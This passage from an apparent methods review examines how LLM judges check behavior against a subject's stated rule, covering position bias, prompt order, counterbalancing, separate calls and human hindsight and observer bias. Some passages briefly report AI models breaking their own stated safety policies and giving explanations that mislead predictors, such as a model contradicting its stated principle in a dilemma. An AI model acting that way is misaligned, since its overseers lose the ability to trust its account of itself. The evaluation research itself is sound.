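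Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested several instructions against a different bias, the tendency to pick scores from certain positions in a list, in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* Telling judges to ignore the order left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Having them check the options step by step left 92%, and adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, left 66%. For the shopper's rule, worked examples might show that a gap of two stars counts as clearly worse and a gap of 0.1 stars does not. These could help judges apply the cutoff more consistently, but unless the examples came from the shopper, the researcher would be supplying part of the rule's meaning.

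### The order of scores and criteria

Position bias is easy to miss because a judge also has good reasons to give some scores more often than others. To separate position bias from these reasons, Xu and colleagues rotated the list of scores from 1 to 5 through ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%, against 16.8% for the last), and GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often. Because the bias differs between judges, a researcher can't correct for it without measuring it for each one.

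The bias also appears when a judge has only two options, as it would have when choosing between "violation" and "compliant". On a two-point scale, both Gemma models chose the same option on average about 17 percentage points more often in one position than in the other (a Cramér's V of about 0.17). For the two GPT-OSS models, the difference was 4 to 5 points. These judges were rating the quality of text, so the size of the bias may differ for violations. Alternating which verdict the prompt lists first would still be prudent.

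When a judge scores several criteria at once, their order also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The largest difference in average score between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Stated rules often have several parts, and a judge that checks them in one response might treat the first part differently from the last. Weng and colleagues found a related effect when they moved a policy's exceptions to the front.

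Averaging over different orders reduces these effects, but it doesn't always bring the judge closer to human raters. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten runs of the usual order. The balanced orders gave a detectably higher correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.08, and never a detectably lower one. Xu and colleagues conclude that mainly strongly biased judges benefit, but on a set of short stories, Gemma-3-12B was more biased than Qwen3.5-27B and gained nothing, while Qwen's correlation rose by 0.076. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the gain from ten, and five achieved 87%, while running the usual order ten times achieved only 8%.

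Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had earlier compared ascending, descending and random lists of scores. They report that GPT-4o's correlations with reference scores mostly changed by no more than 0.03, while those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed by more than 0.05. On one set of 320 responses, Qwen3-8B's correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.51 with a random list. They infer that stronger judges are more robust and that random lists hurt accuracy, but their figures include exceptions to both. With random lists, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose on both datasets that had such scores, from 0.57 to 0.60 on the larger one. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Qwen3-8B, but its correlation changed by as much as 0.08 on the set of 320 responses.

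Correlations also don't reflect uniform shifts in scores, which matter most for violation rates. If a new prompt order made a judge one point harsher on every response, the correlation would stay the same. A judge of stated rules that became harsher in this way would report more violations for everyone.

### Rule first or transcript first?

These experiments rearrange parts of the rubric but don't test whether the rubric should come before or after the behavior. Li and colleagues put the rubric after the response, while He and colleagues always put the rule first, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to compare.

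The way language models process text gives a reason to expect a difference. Most of them read from left to right. The internal representation of each token (a word or part of a word) depends only on that token and the ones before it:

$$h_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

A token's representation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When the rule comes first, the model's representation of "clearly worse" is therefore the same whatever the shopper bought. If the transcript comes first, that representation can differ from one shopper to the next, because the model has already processed the purchases when it reads the rule.

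Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, showed how much this can matter in multiple-choice reading tests. They gave 21 small open models a passage either before or after the question and its answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. When the passage comes last, the model represents the options without it and has to do all the matching at the final step. Several further results support this explanation:

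- In models that read in both directions, the gap almost disappeared.
- Preventing the options from drawing on a passage that came first lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points.
- Step-by-step reasoning, which adds new tokens after both the passage and the options, reduced the gap to 7.5 points.

The effect isn't limited to small models. Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 11.8 points, which fell to 2.0 when it reasoned first.

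In a reading test, the passage should influence how the model reads the options. The same pathway could let a transcript influence how a judge reads the rule. This suggests, but does not show, that transcript-first prompts cause more contamination than rule-first prompts. Ok and Lee measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and no published experiment appears to have compared how the two orders affect a judge's reading of a rule.

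Even if the hypothesis is right, a rule-first prompt doesn't stop the transcript from affecting how the model reads the rule. The model computes its verdict after both texts and draws on both. Its representation of "clearly worse" may not contain a cutoff until it has to decide about a particular purchase, and by then it has processed all ten. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict also writes its interpretation after both texts, in either order. Since reasoning shrank the gap in the reading tests, such a judge may be contaminated about equally whichever text comes first.

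Putting the transcript before the rule may make the judge more accurate. In another test, Ok and Lee had models answer questions from five retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. Putting the passages before the question raised the score by 15 points out of 100. If a rule works like a question, putting the transcript first would help the judge apply the rule, but the judge would also process the rule's wording with the transcript already in context, so the transcript could affect how it reads the rule. Repeating the rule after a long transcript as a reminder would involve the same trade-off.

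### Counterbalancing

A researcher can measure the effect of order by having judges evaluate every item in both orders, which is called counterbalancing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has a design that would work as a template, in which five judges each gave six verdicts per pair of answers, one for each combination of two orders and three versions of the instructions. To study contamination, the researcher would show judges both the compliant and the violating transcript from the transcript-swap test in each prompt order.

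The following results are invented. As before, the judge writes down its reading of the rule, and the researcher counts how many of 100 probe purchases that reading forbids.

| Prompt order | Compliant transcript | Violating transcript | Shift caused by the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 36 | 32 | −4 |
| Transcript first | 36 | 28 | −8 |
| Average of both | 36 | 30 | −6 |

If the left-to-right hypothesis is right, the shift should be larger in the second row than in the first. If changing the order made the same difference for both transcripts, that would be an ordinary order effect, because it wouldn't depend on what the shopper did.

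Averaging over orders works well when a judge compares two answers. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes each verdict as the sum of a preference for one answer, $q$, and a preference for one position, $b$. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $q$ but not of $b$:

$$v_{\text{original}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{swapped}} = -q + b, \qquad q = \frac{v_{\text{original}} - v_{\text{swapped}}}{2}.$$

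The position preference cancels out completely. This matters for a judge such as Nemotron, which had a position preference of 0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2 but a preference between the answers of only −0.07.

Averaging the two prompt orders doesn't cancel contamination, because swapping the rule and the transcript doesn't reverse what the shopper did. If the actions shift the reading by $c_1$ with the rule first and $c_2$ with the transcript first, the average shift is $(c_1 + c_2)/2$. This is zero only if the two shifts are equal and opposite, and there is no reason to expect that. In the invented example, averaging leaves a shift of 6 points, which is larger than the shift from the rule-first prompt alone. Averaging also doesn't correct a judge that is too strict or misreads the rule in both orders.

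Counterbalancing is still useful when nobody knows which order is better. Actions whose verdict changes with the order are good candidates for human review, if the researcher has also rerun identical prompts to see how often verdicts change by chance. Counterbalancing also keeps order from distorting a comparison between groups, as it would if prompts put the rule first for human subjects and last for AI models. If the budget allows only one order per subject, the researcher can assign the orders at random within each group. The comparison between groups is then fair on average, although each subject's violation rate still depends on the order it was assigned.

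## Do separate calls prevent contamination?

Whichever text comes first in a joint call, the judge has the shopper's purchases in its prompt when it decides what "clearly worse" means. Split calls take them out. One request asks for the reading of the rule, and a later step compares that reading with the transcript. As long as nothing in the first request depends on the purchases,

$$Q(T \mid \text{rule}, \text{situation}, \text{actions}) = Q(T \mid \text{rule}, \text{situation}),$$

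so the purchases can't contaminate the reading. This follows from the design, without any experiment.

A reading of the rule made without the purchases can still be wrong or vary from run to run. Separate calls can also fail to prevent contamination if the first request indirectly reveals the actions, or if the judge reinterprets the reading in a later call that includes the transcript.

### Formalizing the rule and comparing by program

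The strictest version turns the rule into code before the comparison starts. For the shopper, it has four steps:

1. A first call receives the sentence "I choose the cheaper item unless it is clearly worse" and a list of the facts on record for each pair, such as prices and customer ratings. It doesn't receive the purchases.
2. The call returns a test that a computer can run, for example "violation if the shopper bought the more expensive item and the cheaper item's rating was less than one star lower".
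3. The researcher stores the test and doesn't change it again.
4. A program applies the test to the ten pairs.

If the transcript is free text, another call has to extract the purchases and ratings first, and that call shouldn't see the rule. Let $g_i$ be the number of stars by which the cheaper item's rating falls short in pair $i$, and $c$ the cutoff from the first call. The number of violations is

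$$V(c) = \#\{\, i : \text{the shopper bought the more expensive item and } g_i < c \,\}.$$

A cutoff of one star gives 3 violations, and a cutoff of half a star gives 2. Because judges are noisy, the researcher should run the first call several times. If six of ten runs returned one star and four returned half a star, the average would be 2.6 violations, and the researcher could report that the count is 2 or 3 depending on the reading.

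Mittal's audit of self-stated safety policies follows this plan for 47,496 responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted each stated policy into a type, using only the audited model's answers to five questions about it. A program labeled the responses by searching for 48 refusal phrases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 decided the unclear cases from the request and the response, without seeing the policy. Another program compared each label with the policy's prediction for that prompt. For example, GPT-4.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests involving threats and intimidation, but it refused 72 of 207 such prompts, a consistency score of 0.348.

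| Rule type | What the model says it does | Prediction for a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Refuses every request in the category | Refuse |
| Conditional | Refuses unless a stated condition holds | Refuse |
| Adaptive | Decides by conditions and by framing, such as fiction | Refuse |
| Opaque | Gives no testable policy | None |

The last column shows how little of each rule the types keep. All 14,072 violations came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful prompts with 9,000 rewordings. Every scorable type predicts a refusal for those prompts, so the consistency score on them is just the model's refusal rate. The types also leave out the rule's scope. All four models said they refuse every request about animal poisoning, and the prompts in that category include one asking for a list of ten endangered fishes and how to fish them. That request isn't about poisoning, but the audit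 counts answering it as a violation. This error counts against the model, but it isn't contamination, because the audit would make the same prediction whatever the model did.

A rule's type even seems to determine how many prompts count. GPT-4.1 stated Adaptive rules in 32 of the 45 categories, with an average score of 0.636, yet only 6% of its 1,879 violations, about 113, were the kind Adaptive rules produce. If only ten prompts per category counted, there would be about 116 such violations, but the threats category alone had 207 prompts. If those ten were the original wordings, they were also easier, because GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and only 23% of the rewordings. GPT-4.1 scored 0.545 overall, well above DeepSeek's 0.294, but on Absolute rules alone the two models scored 0.324 and 0.264.

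Under Mittal's scoring rules, a model with an Absolute rule breaks it by answering a harmless prompt that only resembles the forbidden kind. That is a condemning reading, since a promise to refuse burglary instructions doesn't cover harmless questions. The reported results don't match these scoring rules. All four models had stated Absolute rules, and they refused only 36% to 76% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but the audit reports no XSTest violations. Either the audit left those prompts out of its scores or it didn't score them the way it describes.

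For Conditional rules, a judge model decided whether a harmless prompt met the stated condition, although the paper describes the comparison as free of model calls. The separation still holds because the judge saw the rule and a description of the prompt but not the response.

If every rule must be testable, some rules can't be scored. For 13 of 45 categories (29%), o4-mini gave no usable policy, in one case replying only that it couldn't share that. Its score of 0.800, the highest of the four, covers only the remaining categories and falls to 0.568 if the missing ones count against it. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with DeepSeek on 86.7% of the rule types but reclassified 13 of o4-mini's Absolute rules as Opaque, which could roughly double the unscorable share. A formalizer might likewise decline to give a cutoff for "clearly worse". Dropping every such rule would limit the study to subjects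 who speak precisely, so the share of unscorable rules should be reported with the violation rate.

Mittal didn't also give a judge the same rules and responses in a joint call, so the audit can't show whether separating the calls changed any scores. It may have changed very little with rules as blunt as "I refuse everything". A rule like the shopper's would be a harder test.

### Fixing one reading and reusing it

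Some rules can't be checked by code. If an agent promises to be polite unless a customer is abusive, a judge has to read every message. The researcher can still write down beforehand how to interpret the rule and give the judge that text in place of the original rule.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that does this for essay grading and similar tasks. A model first converts a scoring rubric into a checklist of 20 items with rules about evidence, without seeing any of the texts it will grade. The system stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that makes any later change detectable, and uses the same checklist for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and has to support its scores with quotations from the text. The system then uses 200 human-scored examples to adjust the results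 to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of the locking by running a version in which GPT-4o-mini interpreted the original rubric while grading each text. The table shows agreement with human scores as weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Texts | Locked checklist | Rubric interpreted during grading |
|---|---|---|
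| Argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.614 | 0.548 |

This comes closest to comparing split and joint calls, because the judge interprets the standard without the text in one version and next to the text in the other. Locking helped slightly on all four sets, but no difference reaches twice its standard error if the two scores in each row are treated as independent. Besides changing when the judge interprets the standard, locking also gave every text the same checklist. The results were measured against human scores, which may be contaminated in the same way.

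Locking doesn't make the first reading reliable, either. When Hong and colleagues converted the rubric for summaries three times, the number of checklist items that called for a quotation from a single sentence varied widely, with a mean of 11.7 out of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking keeps whichever version is produced, so for the shopper, the first call might settle on half a star by chance, and that cutoff would apply to all ten pairs. The researcher should lock several readings, compare their counts, and use the same set of readings for all subjects who state their rule in the same words.

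In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) also don't show the responses to the model that interprets the rubric. Their compiler turns the rubric into a graph in which a judge answers separate questions and fixed operations combine the answers. In the shopper example, the judge would answer two questions: did the shopper buy the more expensive item, and was the cheaper item clearly worse? A program would then report a violation if the first answer is yes and the second is no, so applying the exception would not depend on the judge.

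On four datasets, the graph exactly matched the reference scores more often than a simple weighted average of the same answers did, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. This supports leaving the logic of a rule to a program, but it isn't evidence about hiding the behavior, because the two methods differed only in how they combined the judge's answers.

The system also compiles a new graph for every item, so the cutoff for "clearly worse" could change from one pair of products to the next. These changes would be noise rather than contamination, but one shopper's ten purchases should all be judged by the same cutoff. The automatic checks cover only a graph's structure and accept the first valid graph, so one that had lost a qualifier such as "clearly" would pass.

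Both systems show the judge the fixed standard and the behavior together at the last step. If the standard says "noticeably worse", the judge still has to decide how much worse that is, and the purchases can still influence that decision. This is easy to fix for the shopper because whether the cheaper item is clearly worse depends only on the two products. The judge can answer that question without knowing which one the shopper bought, and only the program needs that information.

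### Predicting behavior from the rule

The same idea works without any written cutoff. A predictor receives the rule and one pair of products at a time, and identifies which purchases the rule allows. A program then checks the purchases against the predictor's answers. The answers in this example are invented.

| Pairs | How far the cheaper item's rating falls short | The rule allows | The shopper bought | Result |
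|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not at all | Cheaper item only | Cheaper item | Complies |
| 1 | 1.5 stars | Either item | More expensive item | Complies |
| 1 | 0.5 stars | Can't tell | More expensive item | Unscorable |
| 1 | 0.2 stars | Cheaper item only | More expensive item | Violation |
| 1 | 0 stars | Cheaper item only | More expensive item | Violation |

The violation rate is 2 out of 9 scorable purchases, or 22%. The predictor must identify what the rule allows, not what the shopper will probably do. If it predicted behavior instead, it might predict that the shopper will buy the more expensive item at a gap of 1.5 stars. A shopper who bought the cheaper item would then prove the prediction wrong without breaking the rule.

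Researchers use a related method, counterfactual simulatability, to test whether AI models explain themselves accurately. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, trace the idea to earlier work and were the first to apply it to free-text explanations. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write such follow-up questions, asked people or GPT-4 to infer the answers from the explanation, and compared them with the model's real answers. The score, called simulation precision, is

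$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{follow-up questions where the inferred and real answers match}}{\text{follow-up questions that the explanation settles}}.$$

If the explanation is a stated rule, this score is one minus the violation rate. GPT-4's explanations scored between 81% and 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. But the explanations determined the answer to only about 59% of the follow-up questions written for this dataset, so unscorable cases are common here too.

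People also disagreed about what the explanations implied, even though their instructions framed the task as logical entailment. Cohen's kappa between human annotators was 0.504 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.265 on a task about choosing the better of two replies. GPT-4 agreed with the humans about as much as they agreed with one another. Hiding the behavior from the judge therefore leaves much of the ambiguity, but it prevents the judge from using the subject's later behavior to resolve it.

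In these tests the observer usually does see a little of the behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the prediction as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}),$$

where $x$ is the original question, $y$ the model's answer, $e$ its explanation and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the new question. An explanation usually makes no sense without the answer it explains, so the observer needs $y$. A stated rule can stand alone, and a study of violations should use only $P(e, x_{\text{cf}})$. A single purchase shown next to the rule could be enough to suggest how loosely the shopper means "clearly".

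An observer can also predict behavior correctly without learning anything from the rule. Someone who always guesses "cheaper" would be right about six of the shopper's ten purchases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict each answer with and without the explanation. They express the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

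$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the rule raised the guesser's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain would be 0.2/0.4, or 50%. A negative gain would mean that the rule made the guesser less accurate at predicting the behavior. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on topics such as heart disease and moral dilemmas, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

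Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. One case is close to a clear violation of a stated rule. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, saying that its principle was not to take active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. The predictors had inferred from the principle that it wouldn't swerve, and they didn't need to see the second choice to do so.

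However, explanations don't always help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behavior on open-ended prompts, with five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two ordinary models gave the predictors no advantage. After the same two models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. These explanations helped the weak predictors and misled the strong ones. The results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because that study used short profiles with a few listed attributes, where a reason such as age is easy to apply to the next profile.

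Open-ended behavior is also harder to compare with a prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the wording. For a rule like this, the predictor has to name a feature that a program or a second judge can look for.

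A mismatch between prediction and behavior may come from a weak predictor or a misread rule rather than from hypocrisy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human users and language models as predictors, which would help to distinguish predictor error from hypocrisy. None of these experiments tests for contamination, because they vary whether the predictor sees the explanation, not whether it sees the later behavior.

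### One call per rule is a different split

In studies that compare "separate" and "joint" calls, "separate" often means that each rule or criterion gets its own call. The judge still sees a rule and the behavior together in every call.

For example, Liao and colleagues found that judges were more lenient about a rule when it was one of 57 than when it was the only one. In one scenario, a user asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin for sleep, and the AI says that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. The judge could read the AI's reply both times, so the comparison tests the influence of the other rules, not the behavior.

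Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its overall verdict on a set of rules differs from the strictest verdict it gives in separate calls. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise comes from errors adding up across the separate calls. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of compliant cases in each call, and the errors were independent, 57 calls would produce at least one false violation in $1 - 0.99^{57}$, or about 44%, of fully compliant scenarios. The comparisons for single rules, which also showed more leniency in the full set, don't have this problem. But a researcher who splits a subject's policy into a dozen clauses and counts any violation as a breach of the whole will accumulate errors in the same way.

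The researchers also tried to get the benefit of separate calls within one call by having the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. Inconsistency fell for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but rose for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exemptions worked better. It made about a fifth of the scenarios consistent and only 4% newly inconsistent. Rewriting is an option for a company that owns its rulebook, but not for a researcher studying someone else's rule.

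The evidence is mixed on whether using one call per criterion makes judges more accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. They measured agreement with human preferences using macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible verdicts. When the judges had to give reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points on average, and every judge did worse. When they didn't have to give reasons, the difference was 0.2 points.

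The judges' reasons were about twice as long in separate calls, and the preferences expressed in those reasons matched the human ones slightly less often. Each judge answered only once per condition, so the study doesn't show how much identical reruns would differ, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a loss for all twelve judges.

By contrast, Liao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which separate calls gave better results for rubric compliance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language-model judges on nine sets of human-labeled texts, with and without separate calls, keeping the wording of each criterion identical. They were testing whether cheap classifiers could replace such judges, and they reached the same conclusions either way.

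The 3.0-point loss is a reason not to assume that more calls are better, but it is no reason to avoid separating the rule from the behavior, since the judges in PRIMEAPE saw both answers in every call. A researcher can give the first call the subject's whole rule without the transcript, which keeps the clauses in context with one another, as the subject wrote them.

### What the first call needs to see

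Withholding material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges the same claims with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, barely better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing documents, even though prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

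For example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an answer. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs without the passages. When the prompt included them, the judge identified a price per square foot in one passage.

These judges had to check facts, whereas the first call in a split design only interprets a rule. It can do that without seeing the purchases, but it may need other context. The model should know that the ratings run from one to five stars, which question the shopper was answering, and what kinds of products were on offer. If it doesn't know what the records contain, it might define "worse" as less durable, and the program would have no data on durability. To interpret an AI agent's rule about "the file", the model may need a description of the folder at the start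 of the task.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors they found with the full source. A plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Stating the requirements for an answer reduced false complaints more than any other addition did. For a split design, these results favor a short task description over a long background file. But someone has to choose what the description includes, and that choice can depend on what the subject did.

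### The leaks that remain

Separate calls block only the direct route from the transcript to the reading. Several indirect ones stay open unless the researcher closes them.

| Leak | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Selective questions | The researcher asks whether "clearly worse" covers 0.2 stars because the shopper paid more at that gap | Choose the cases before looking at the transcript, or ask about all of them |
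| Behavior in the stated rule | "I buy the cheaper one, though I did splurge on headphones" | Ask for the rule before the task, or cut the remark |
| Labels | The prompt mentions that the subject failed an earlier audit | Use neutral identifiers |
| Fact extraction with the rule in view | A call that records whether an agent made a backup also sees its promise to make one | Withhold the rule from that call |
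| A vague reading | The locked text says "noticeably worse", and the judge applies it with the purchases in view | Require a cutoff, or hide the purchase |
| Revision after the count | The researcher finds three violations harsh and lowers the cutoff | Store the reading, with a hash, before the comparison |
| Calibration | The researcher adjusts the judge to match people who saw the rule and the transcript together | Use blinded coders |

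Asking about only selected cases is an easy source of contamination to overlook because it looks like diligence. A formalizer that receives only the four pairs in which the shopper paid more can infer that those are the awkward cases, even with the purchases removed. It may then write a cutoff that puts them on one side or the other. Showing it all ten pairs, or none, avoids this hint.

Transcripts of AI agents are harder to clean than the shopper's pairs, because each action changes the next situation. Buying one product doesn't change the next pair. Suppose an agent promised to back up a file before editing it. If the first call sees the folder after every step, the appearance of a second copy reveals the backup even when the agent's commands are deleted. For an agent, the safest material is the situation at the start of the task, or a set of invented situations that is the same for every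 subject.

Before relying on separate calls, a researcher can test whether the first request leaks information about the subject's behavior. The researcher gives another model the exact text of that request and asks it to guess whether the subject kept its rule. Some rules are easier to keep than others, so the model may guess correctly without a leak, and the researcher should compare its guesses with guesses made from the rule alone. If guesses from the full request are more accurate across many subjects, something else in the request carries information about the behavior, and the researcher can remove one part at a time until the advantage disappears.

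## Do human coders make the same error?

A judge's agreement with human coders is weak evidence that the judge is accurate if those coders also interpret the rule to fit the behavior. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people change their reading of a subject's stated rule after seeing what the subject did. But psychologists have measured how knowing a result changes people's view of what came before it, and medical researchers how knowing a patient's treatment changes an assessor's view of the patient.

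### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprinted from 1975), students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

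In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. A British victory, for example, rose from 34% to 57%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because news of a victory is some evidence about which army was stronger. So in two further experiments, Fischhoff told students to set the outcome aside.

| What the students had to estimate | Average increase for the reported outcome |
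|---|---|
| How probable each outcome was | 10.8 points |
| What they would have answered without knowing the outcome | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered | 8.7 points |

Neither instruction reduced the effect by a statistically significant amount. The instruction in the second row is close to telling a coder to ignore the transcript while interpreting the rule. The results varied between descriptions, though. For the Gurkha war, the average increase in that row was only about 1 point, which Fischhoff attributes to sampling error.

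The students also rated the relevance of each statement in the description to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, their relevance ratings still depended on which outcome they had read. These ratings are the closest the experiments come to contamination, because the text stayed the same and its perceived significance changed, but none of the students had to interpret what a sentence required.

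FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60 standard deviations). One of the failures is based on a nonsignificant difference, which could mean that there was no effect or that the sample was too small to detect it.

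### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias concerns how likely a result seemed. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, held the probabilities fixed and tested whether the result still changed people's opinion of the decision. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Twenty students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, good outcomes raised the ratings by 0.70 points.

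Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no but still showed the bias, and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they hadn't taken the outcome into account, yet their ratings favored the successes by 0.29 to 1.43 points. So a researcher can't check for contamination by asking coders whether the transcript influenced them.

Each of these students rated the same decision with both outcomes, which might have suggested to them that the outcome was supposed to matter. The fifth experiment avoided this problem by having 111 students say whether they would let another student choose gambles for both of them, before and after reading how that student's first two choices had turned out. Of the 56 who read about two wins, 18 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, 5 became more willing and 20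 became less willing. The other 67 students didn't change. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the first experiment with 692 online participants, in which outcomes again affected the ratings.

Transcripts often include consequences as well as actions. Suppose two AI agents promise to back up a file before editing it, and both rely on the program's undo history. One agent's edit goes well and the other's destroys the file. The agents did the same thing, so a coder should give both the same verdict, but may decide that undo history counts as a backup only for the first agent. Cutting each transcript off before the consequences appear would prevent this and usually remove nothing the coder needs.

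### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial

Clinical trials give the best estimate of how much blinding matters in practice, because some had both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 such trials, which included 4,391 patients. The assessors made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were subjective.

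For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 favors the treatment. They then compared the two kinds of assessor:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{unblinded}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{blinded}}}$$

The pooled ratio was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would on average have found about 0.51, which makes the treatment look much more effective. The ratios for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

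| Group | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards the treated patients. Only the extra leniency towards the treated patients resembles contamination, since it depends on what the assessor knew about the patient.

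Blinded and unblinded assessors nevertheless agreed on a median of 78% of patients. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the effect. An invented example shows how so few cases can matter. A blinded coder finds 20 violations in 100 actions by people and 20 in 100 by AI models. An unblinded coder excuses 6 of the people's violations and agrees about everything else. The two coders agree on 97% of actions, with a kappa of 0.90, but the unblinded coder reports violation rates of 14% for people and 20% for AI models. The odds ratio for people relative to AI models falls from 1 to 0.65.

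A companion review by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, covered 16 trials in which assessors used rating scales. Unblinded assessors again favored the treatment, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. That increased the estimated effect by 68%, with a confidence interval of 14% to 230%.

Comparisons between different trials show weaker effects of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a pooled ratio of 1.01 for trials without blinded assessors compared with trials that had them, across objective and subjective outcomes combined. Objective outcomes, such as death, leave little room for bias, which may explain part of this. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no average effect across 858 trials, even for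 subjective harms (a ratio of 1.01). An assessor who hopes that a drug works also has a motive to overlook its harms, so this is evidence against a bias that appears everywhere. However, different trials vary in much more than blinding, so *The impact of blinding on trial results* gives more weight to comparisons within a trial, rating their certainty as moderate and that of comparisons between trials as low.

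Deciding what "clearly worse" means is at least as subjective as deciding whether a wound has healed, so some bias in unblinded rule coding is likely. Its direction is harder to predict, because unblinded trial assessors tend to favor the new treatment, while a coder may hope to find that AI models break their own stated rules, may hope to find that they follow them, or may have no preference.

### Disapproval of the actor

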